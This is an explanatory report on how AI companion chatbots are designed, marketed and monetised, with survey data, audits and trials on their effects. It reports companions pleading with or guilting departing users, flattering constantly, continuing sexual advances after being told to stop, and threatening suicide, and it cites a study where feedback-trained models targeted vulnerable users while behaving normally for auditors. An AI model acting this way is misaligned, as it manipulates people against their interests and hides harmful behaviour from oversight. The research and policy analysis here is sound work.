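# Regulating persona design and emotional marketing of AI companions

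## What AI companions are and how they are sold

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or markets to sustain a personal relationship with its user over many conversations. Some users treat it as a friend, some as a romantic partner, and some just want something that replies at any hour. Companion chatbots predate ChatGPT. Microsoft launched Xiaoice for the Chinese market in 2014. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies, later made it easier to give a chatbot a consistent character that can talk about almost anything.

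*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law review article by a retired Texas appeals judge, gives user counts of more than 660 million for Xiaoice, 150 million for Snapchat's My AI, 40 million for Replika and 25 million for Character.AI. These counts probably mix registered accounts with active users, so they are useful only as a rough guide to scale.

Legal scrutiny of AI companions followed their growth. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled a wrongful-death lawsuit brought by a Florida mother who blamed her fourteen-year-old son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into them.

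### Apps, characters and assistants

Dedicated companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai sell little besides a relationship with an AI character. Replika offers a single character as a friend, partner or mentor, while Character.AI lets people talk and role-play with many characters.

Other companies add companion characters to products people already use for something else. Snapchat did this with My AI. Meta added 28 characters to WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions to its assistant, Grok, in July 2025, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025).

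General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not AI companions on the definition above, because their makers did not build them as companions, but many people use them that way. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. ChatGPT was the most-used chatbot for 54% of them, and Character.AI for 1%.

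A law limited to products built as companions would miss most of these conversations, but one that applied to every chatbot somebody confides in would cover nearly the whole industry. *AI Companions*, a briefing from the think tank American Action Forum, records that companies have already complained that California's law is too broad.

### What sets a persona

A persona is the character a chatbot presents: its name, voice, appearance, backstory, temperament and stated feelings. Persona design is how a company shapes that character. The same underlying model can play a curt research assistant or a doting girlfriend, depending on what the company builds around it.

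The cheapest tool for shaping a persona is a page of written instructions, usually called a system prompt, that the company places ahead of every conversation and the user normally never sees. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude assistant. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes the May 2025 version, which forbids opening a reply with praise for the user's question: Claude "skips the flattery and responds directly". A companion company can just as easily write instructions with the opposite aim, giving the character a name, an age and a hometown and telling it to say it has missed the user since yesterday. Users can write instructions too. Google's suggested text for a customised Gemini asks for a running coach who will "be positive, upbeat and motivating".

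A company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on sample conversations, or on ratings of its replies, until it adopts the desired manner without being instructed to. A regulator can demand a copy of written instructions and read them, but someone has to test the model to detect a trained disposition, because it exists only as numbers inside the model.

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so AI companions need separate software to remember their users. This software saves facts about the user, looks up the relevant ones when a new message arrives, and adds them to the text from which the model generates its reply. In Meta's example, a user who asks for breakfast ideas mentions being vegan, and later recipes take that into account. A companion can recall more sensitive facts the same way, such as the name of an ex-husband or the date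 of a funeral.

Companies also shape a persona through voice and avatar. OpenAI describes its ChatGPT voices by temperament, calling "Ember" confident and optimistic and "Maple" cheerful and candid. The Grok companions included an animated fox and a goth anime girl in fishnet stockings.

Berrick and Gray distinguish personality (human-like traits) from personalisation (adaptation to an individual user). Personalisation mainly creates problems for privacy law, while personality can lead to manipulation and emotional dependency even if the company stores no personal data. A companion generally needs both, because without memory of the user it would have to start the relationship over in each conversation.

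Users customise their chatbots less than the marketing of customisable friends might suggest. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 19% had named their chatbot, 16% had set its personality traits, and 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them. More than half, 55%, had customised nothing, so they were using the persona the company shipped.

Engineered intimacy is closeness that a product is deliberately designed to produce in its user. Intent is hard to establish because people also get attached to products that nobody sold to them as friends. In the summary of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 36% of respondents felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, yet about four in five mainly used ChatGPT or Gemini. One respondent said of the chatbot's apparent affection, "That's what it is paid to do." Attachment alone proves little about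 design, so evidence of engineering has to come from the product's instructions, its training and what the company chose to measure and reward.

### How companions earn money

Most of the revenue models are familiar from mobile games. In apps with subscriptions, basic chat is typically free, and a monthly or yearly fee unlocks features such as voice calls, longer memory or a romantic mode. In apps with their own currency, users buy tokens and spend them on outfits, gifts or extra messages, which makes the price of each purchase harder to see. Some apps sell individual features outright.

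With advertising, the customer is the advertiser rather than the user. Browning notes that companion companies can share user data with third parties for targeted advertising, and that they also want users' conversations to improve their models. Long chats are useful to the companies for both purposes.

These revenue models give companies different incentives. A company that sells advertising earns more when users spend more time in the app and disclose more about themselves. One that sells in-app currency earns more when users buy on impulse. One that sells subscriptions earns more when users stay, which gives it some reason to make the app useful, since subscribers who get nothing from it will cancel. But it also loses revenue if a lonely subscriber makes friends and no longer needs the app.

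The dedicated apps are still a small business. The American Action Forum counts 337 that were earning revenue worldwide in 2025, 128 of them released that year, with combined mobile revenue of $82 million in the first six months. That averages less than $250,000 per app. The same briefing expects $120 million by December, which would mean lower revenue in the second half even though the market is growing. Investors are attracted by how often people come back. Axios cites data from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in the field, indicating that companion apps average more than ten times as many user sessions a month as either general assistants or messaging apps.

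### Selling the feeling

Emotional marketing uses feelings such as loneliness, affection or guilt to sell a product, in advertisements or in conversations with the companion. Berrick and Gray observe that some companies present their work as a solution to the "loneliness epidemic". Companies often make the pitch less directly, by introducing the software as somebody to meet.

In an announcement on 27 September 2023, for example, Meta promised AIs with "more personality, opinions, and interests" and introduced them as "a new cast of characters – all with unique backstories". Little of this described what the software could do. Meta also worked with the celebrity Kendall Jenner to create a chatbot called "Big sis Billie", a name that implies a family relationship from the start.

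xAI's launch of 14 July 2025 relied on sex appeal, at least in the case of the anime girl. Tolan, an app for ages 13 and up that matches each user with an animated alien, had just raised $20 million that same week, and its trailer struck Axios as "directed squarely at teen users".

Promotion of an AI companion can continue inside the conversation, whereas older kinds of advertising end when the customer starts using the product. For instance, a character may tell a user who is leaving that it will be sad alone.

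### How many people use them

Published figures run from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted.

In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 4% of adults said yes when asked whether they ever use chatbots for companionship. 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice, rising to about one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

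Three months later, Rainie and Husser classed 27% of internet-using adults as "companion users", meaning they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusing oneself, which two-thirds of the group had done. Excluding entertainment, the survey mostly agrees with Pew's. Only a fifth of the group had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is about 5% of internet-using adults and close to Pew's number. Between 2% and 3% of internet-using adults had used AI for romantic chat.

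Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults have tried a companion app and 8% are frequent users. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Pew survey, in which only 3% of adults use Character.ai. Many of Verasight's respondents probably had ordinary chatbots in mind.

Policy writers often cite a survey by Common Sense Media, an American research and advocacy group on children and technology, in which 72% of the teenagers surveyed had used an AI companion at least once (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025). The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" (*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 2025). It excluded homework helpers but allowed ChatGPT or Claude to count when a teenager used them as companions. Michael Robb, the group's head of research, told Klein that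 the result was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots (*One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, 2025).

Robb was probably right to wonder. A few months later, in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, only 64% of teenagers reported using chatbots for any purpose, with 16% using them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. About a third of teenagers in the Common Sense survey had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category ranging from romance to conversation practice. The share of teenagers who use a chatbot for company most likely lies between Pew's 12% and that third.

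The evidence on younger children is newer and vaguer. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or roughly a third of all children that age, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, though only 5% would take such problems to a chatbot first. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) and *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) both combine chatbots and companions in their headline figures. In the second, the share reaches nearly three-quarters by age 13. Because these figures measure exposure to chatbots, they cannot show how many children have a relationship with one.

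| Survey | Date and US sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | Ever uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | 18–22 May 2026; 4,031 internet-using adults | Any of seven personal uses in six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Verasight | 11 May 2026; 1,000 adults | Ever used AI companion apps | 35% |
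| Common Sense Media | April–May 2025; 1,060 aged 13–17 | Ever used a digital friend or character, including ChatGPT in that role | 72% |
| Pew Research Center | 25 September–9 October 2025; 1,458 aged 13–17 | Has used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 18–26 March 2026; 1,204 aged 9–17 | Has discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published 27 October 2026; 1,211 aged 9–17 | Ever used an AI chatbot or companion | Nearly half of ages 9–12 |

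### The regulatory question

The warm character that users pay for in an AI companion can also urge them to stay, confide or upgrade, so a rule that removes the persuasion may also remove what they wanted to buy. By contrast, a government can take down a cigarette billboard without changing the cigarette. Scholars in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* disagree about whether the law should treat these systems as consumer products, platforms, medical tools or something closer to relationships. Lawmakers looking for a model have mostly turned to three. Tobacco marketing limits restrict how companies may promote a lawful product that harms and addicts its users. US consumer law prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, including dark patterns, which are designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct people into choices they would not otherwise make. EU law on unfair commercial practices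 prohibits misleading or aggressive conduct that distorts a consumer's decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. It is unclear whether any of these models can help regulators separate the sales tactics from the companionship.

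## How a persona is built to create attachment and revenue

A companion company can try to increase how long people talk, how often they come back and how much they pay. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and how it measures the first two. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in a week-long test in which a user engaged at all, so it roughly tracks return visits. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once, which is closer to time spent.

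Few other companies publish such numbers, so outside researchers mostly have to infer a tactic's purpose from how it works. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited the five most popular apps that focus on simulated relationships with customisable characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They selected these from a list of more than 130 apps, using a filter that excluded Character.AI. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and paid use of each app while recording the screen. Two researchers then independently annotated most of each app's recordings and compared notes.

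The audit team found 276 dark patterns, ranging from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. It counted any interface that benefits the company and disadvantages the user, whatever the designer intended. Of the 276, 87 hid or misstated information, 100 skewed the user's choices, and 89 fit neither group. Many of the examples, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", could appear in an ordinary mobile game, so the total does not measure emotional manipulation. The team also logged 171 instances of anthropomorphism, meaning design that makes software seem human. The method captures a new user's first encounters with an app, but not how often users gave in to a tactic or what happens after months of use.

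For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The paper introduces the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests over their own. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their relationships, so this small sample can't be used to estimate how common any behaviour is. Six participants were dating ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok, so the study also covers products other than companion apps.

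### The first conversations

**Claims of feeling and need** usually come first. The company can put emotions into the character's instructions or training, and add material to the interface that supports these claims. Replika, for instance, shows a diary of what the character "did" and "thought" while the user was away. About 36% of the anthropomorphism that Rauh and colleagues recorded implied that the character had inner states such as emotions and desires.

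A companion that claims to need something builds attachment more effectively than one that only claims to have feelings, because it gives the user something to do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even a small apparent weakness, such as needing to rest, can make people want to look after a machine. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed said good morning to her companion each day and told him she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. Users have to send messages to reassure a character, so this tactic mainly increases the time they spend with it. It can also bring users back if they feel that the character suffers without them.

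**Early self-disclosure** brings forward confidences that people normally take weeks to share. The company supplies a backstory and opening messages in which the character confides something, and the character can also invite the user to do the same. Replika's sign-up includes a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. In all five audited apps, characters expressed openness, vulnerability and pining from the start of the conversation. Participants in the interview study also described companions that ended nearly every turn with a question. When one man told his companion that her words had cheered him up, which might have ended the chat, she asked him to describe exactly how he now felt. These techniques lengthen conversations, which also gives the company more personal details to store.

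**Constant agreement** is harder to trace to a decision. A company can instruct a character to take the user's side, but training on people's ratings can have the same result, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. A participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and he answered that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. By her own account, she then came back more often to ask for his judgment. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyses several long chatbot dialogues and treats continual affirmation as a strategy for holding users' attention that can also isolate them. These are close readings of individual cases, so they explain how affirmation might work but don't measure its effect.

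**Memory used to show care** depends on what the company chooses to save and when its software brings it up. The user sees a character mention a small detail from days ago without being prompted. Leibo and colleagues note that companions usually remember things like birthdays and the names of relatives, because they are meant to build rapport. Such recall made one participant in Chen and Hiniker's study feel as though her companion "genuinely" remembered her. Memory probably helps most with return visits and renewals, since a user who switches to another app has to start again with a companion that doesn't know them.

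### Bringing users back and charging them

**Unprompted messages** let a companion reach someone who is not using the app. The company decides what triggers a message, how often messages go out and whether notifications are on by default. Rauh and colleagues left each app alone for 4 hours and then 25 hours to see what messages arrived. Linky was the most aggressive, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for turning notifications on.

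Notifications from a companion app can continue the story of the relationship, which a shopping app's reminders cannot do. They are meant to increase return visits. When a Character.AI user travelled to see her human boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. At Meta, Nie and colleagues applied a similar idea within the chat by training their model to send unrequested pictures when an image seemed likely to enrich the conversation.

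Linky, Paradot and Replika score the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot awards "relationship points". These three apps also reward users with currency for opening the app each day, and all five apps sell virtual currency. The Replika avatar responds warmly when users buy it clothes or furniture. Linky also has a lottery in which users pay to draw random cards.

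**Putting intimacy behind a paywall** directly increases what users pay. The company decides which parts of the relationship are free and when to ask for money, and it can ask just after the user has become curious. Paradot told the auditors' test user that it was creating memories, then displayed an upgrade offer when the user tried to look at them. Replika puts the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens. Some of what these apps sell is vague, such as Paradot's promise that paying makes the companion "smarter, more emotionally aware".

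A message limit can have a similar effect without any sales pitch. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used BIMOBIMO, an app with a daily allowance of free messages. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and winning him back quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay. The company set the limit, but it is unclear from her account whether it also designed the app to produce such arguments.

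### Resistance to leaving

The auditors ended their test by telling each companion they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began, "Wait, please don't go!" Replika and Linky asked for reasons. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. The test covered only one message per app, so it shows only that such replies occur.

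*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), provides much better evidence. It first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half in the longest conversations. A manipulative reply to a goodbye therefore reaches a minority of conversations, but it reaches the most engaged users most often.

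The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the companion's reply. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although the user's messages were simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

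Two authors sorted the replies by hand. Excluding Flourish, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, which shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and sold no premium extras at the time. The business model may explain the result, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and perhaps in its underlying AI model.

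To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built for the study, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

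| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: the character demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
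| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies used two tactics.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The multiple is so large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained about 80 seconds and three messages. That is small for one conversation, but it could add up for a company with millions of users.

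For regulation, why people stayed matters more than how long they stayed. Participants rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, and the researchers tested which of these accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on time spent, messages sent and words written. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest before leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many participants were simply being polite.

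A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after both, so this tactic does not need an established relationship. Guilt might still matter after a user has spent two years with a companion, but a 15-minute experiment cannot test that. The design was also artificial because participants said goodbye when a timer prompted them, rather than when they wanted to leave.

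The last column of the table shows that people disliked restraint and emotional neglect, and said these tactics would make them more likely to quit. But the fear-of-missing-out reply, which held people longest, did not make them more likely to quit, complain to others or think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The market may therefore not punish the most effective tactic, and a regulator that relied on complaints would probably hear only about the clumsier ones.

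### Who wrote the manipulation?

Suppose a companion begs a user to stay. A designer may have written that behaviour into the character's instructions, the model may have picked it up in training, or the user may have asked for a possessive character. The words can be identical in all three cases, but a court or regulator may treat the cases differently if the legal test depends on intent.

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied to the farewells they collected, and list this as a question for future research. Rauh and colleagues got somewhat further by separating the interface from the model's output. Of their 171 instances of anthropomorphism, 67 were in the interface, 84 in content the model generated, and 20 could have come from either.

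Intent is easiest to show for interface tactics. Somebody at the company must have approved each points table, virtual currency and default notification setting, because a language model does not generate these itself. In a policy brief on the same audit, Pandit, Rauh and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing design elements already known to be manipulative is sufficient evidence of intent. That argument is persuasive for a subscription screen with the companion's face on it, but less so for a sentence that a model produced once and nobody at the company had read.

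Training falls in between, because the company chooses what to reward but not the sentences themselves. At Meta, annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and Nie and colleagues trained a scoring model on those choices. Another model predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. The engineers used such scores to select examples for the next round of training. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

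If guilt keeps people typing, replies that induce it may score well and become more common, even if nobody involved wants a character that makes people feel guilty. The paper does not report that this happened. However, the main response metrics it lists cover things like preachiness, needless refusals and emoji use, and none covers pressure on a user who is trying to leave. Meta could therefore have missed the problem if it arose.

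*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) suggests that such testing could miss harmful behaviour. Researchers trained a model on feedback from simulated users, including in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from context and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor with an ordinary test account would probably see nothing wrong.

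Training for engagement does not always make a chatbot clingy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's general assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart emoji users can attach to a reply. The most heavily trained version received 28% more of them, and its tone became noticeably bubblier. It also said goodbye too often. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. A company that rewards hearts may therefore get a chatbot that ends conversations early, while rewarding continued conversation encourages a chatbot to keep users talking.

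Chai's case suggests that an engagement target alone is not enough to infer manipulation. Its developers were open about optimising for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how they used a scoring model built from user interactions to filter out less engaging replies. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. Yet two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them, although its system may have changed by then.

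Requested role-play complicates matters further because users also shape the personas. In the worst incident in Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with him. Another user had created the character, basing him on a mentally ill figure from a novel she had not read. The company did not write the threat, and she did not ask for it. Users can also steer a general assistant into romance, as several participants seem to have done, even if its maker did not design it to be a partner.

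User-made characters may also account for part of the farewell results. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of those may be popular because they are possessive. The platforms still bear some responsibility, because they decide which characters to promote. Linky has a category for "Yandere" characters, an anime type whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. User-made characters also don't explain Replika's 31%, since Replika offers a single companion that the company itself shapes.

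The distinction between designed and emergent manipulation weakens over time. A company may not know at launch that its model pleads with departing users. Once researchers have published how often its app does this, leaving the behaviour in place is a decision. Testing for it takes little effort. The farewell study needed only a few messages per conversation and two people to read the replies.

### What users are paying for

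Companies can reply that users pay for warmth and continuity, and there is good evidence for part of that. Rauh and colleagues searched almost 14,000 Google Play reviews for comments on the behaviours they had recorded. Reviewers praised human-like features more often than they criticised them, and many complained that their companion forgot things. The sample was small, with at most 20 matching reviews per app for each behaviour. In Chen and Hiniker's study, an autistic man said his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it seemed to understand his trouble with his family. Another participant chose an app because it allowed explicit images.

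The reply therefore applies to an affectionate manner, a stable personality, memory that the user can control, check-in messages that the user has switched on, and sexual content for adults who want it. It also applies to a fair amount of agreement, since people often want a friend who takes their side, but the reply is less convincing when the companion endorses everything they do. A company also has to charge for something, and a clearly priced subscription for voice calls or longer memory is a legitimate way to do so.

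User enjoyment does not justify hidden prices, currencies that obscure what things cost, or notifications that take four settings to turn off. It is weakest as a justification for companions that resist a user's attempt to leave. Enjoyment was not why participants in the farewell experiments stayed, and Flourish operates without the tactic. Nor does enjoyment justify unwanted sexual advances. Two women in the interview study told their companions to stop sexualising the conversation, and the companions carried on.

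Affection levels and characters' claims to need the user are harder to judge. Some users enjoy looking after a character or working towards the next level, as people do with virtual pets. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, opposes implying that the AI has needs which the user is responsible for meeting. It would still allow warm replies if the chatbot is honest about not being human and lets conversations end naturally. That seems about right for teenagers. For adults, a company could offer a setting that turns the neediness off and see how many paying users leave it on. A jealous character that an adult has chosen would then be part of the service, but the jealousy should stop when the user steps out of the story and asks to cancel.

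## What studies show about benefits and harms

The best evidence on whether AI companions leave users better or worse off comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who talks to which chatbot. Any later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot rather than from the kind of person who would have chosen it. Many of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one, and most effects in this field are small.

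### Trials that vary the chatbot's manner

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

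After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that users of the expressive voice ended up slightly less lonely than text users and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (regression coefficients of −0.03 and −0.11). The adjustment is a weakness because the voice itself affected how long people talked (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 with text). People given personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the team registered its questions about voice and topic in advance, so it did not choose these comparisons after seeing the data.

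More alarmingly, people in the trial who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end. But the trial didn't assign them the extra time, so this correlation doesn't show that it caused these outcomes. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in both loneliness and socialising may just reflect the season. Participants talked to the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of about 28, which is little compared with a devoted companion user, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot before.

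Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing persona design itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They built a "steering vector", a fixed adjustment to a model's internal calculations that can be turned up or down. Turning it up made Meta's Llama model warmer, more emotional and more likely to claim experiences of its own. Turning it down made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and the participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

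In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to "wanting" something without "liking" it, a distinction from addiction research.

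Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was more than halfway in warmth from the unmodified Llama model to that peak. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps because the warm versions seemed to remember people even when they could not.

The persona's warmth made almost no difference to wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between people who used the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, and the difference in social health was also close to zero. This is good evidence against a warm persona either helping or harming the average adult over a month. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more, with people who discussed emotional matters finishing 0.06 SD worse in emotional health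 than people who discussed politics.

An average can hide a minority who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed. In 23% of them, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell. The researchers estimate one extra person with this profile for every 23 exposed to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. They describe the profile as a signal of "dependency formation", but it is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a clinical diagnosis.

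*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of constant agreement, another technique that companion apps use. Some American adults discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed whatever they thought, in 12 conversations over three weeks. Others got a neutral version, a challenging version or no chatbot. People with the agreeable version ended up rating their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

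But they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. The satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep, so everyday chat might produce a weaker effect. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Letting users choose a personality would therefore probably not protect them from flattery.

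### Trials that compare companions with other activities

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the companion, and by about the same amount among those who talked to a person. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded half of their recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included them.

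The researchers then ran a week-long version of the experiment. Loneliness fell after each daily session, by 5.9 points on average, and was lower than in a control group that only answered the survey. But the gap between the groups did not widen over the week, so the sessions seem to have given the same temporary relief each day rather than a benefit that built up.

A further experiment by the same team isolated the effect of the persona by using the same underlying model, GPT-4, with different instructions. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant reduced it by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not reduce it. Feeling heard explained more of the advantage than Jessie's competence did. The warmth therefore accounts for most of the benefit, at least in the short term, and a rule that forced companions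 to talk like assistants would remove much of that benefit.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week Canadian trial in which 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that the human pairs had briefly met face to face first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. The result is compatible with the Harvard experiments. The abstract of Li's thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, distinguishes between lasting change and the immediate lift from a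 conversation, which earlier work had shown.

The overview also reports a more favourable result. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not have the app. This is evidence that companions can help, but weaker evidence that the popular ones do, because a wellness app may work differently from an app that sells romance.

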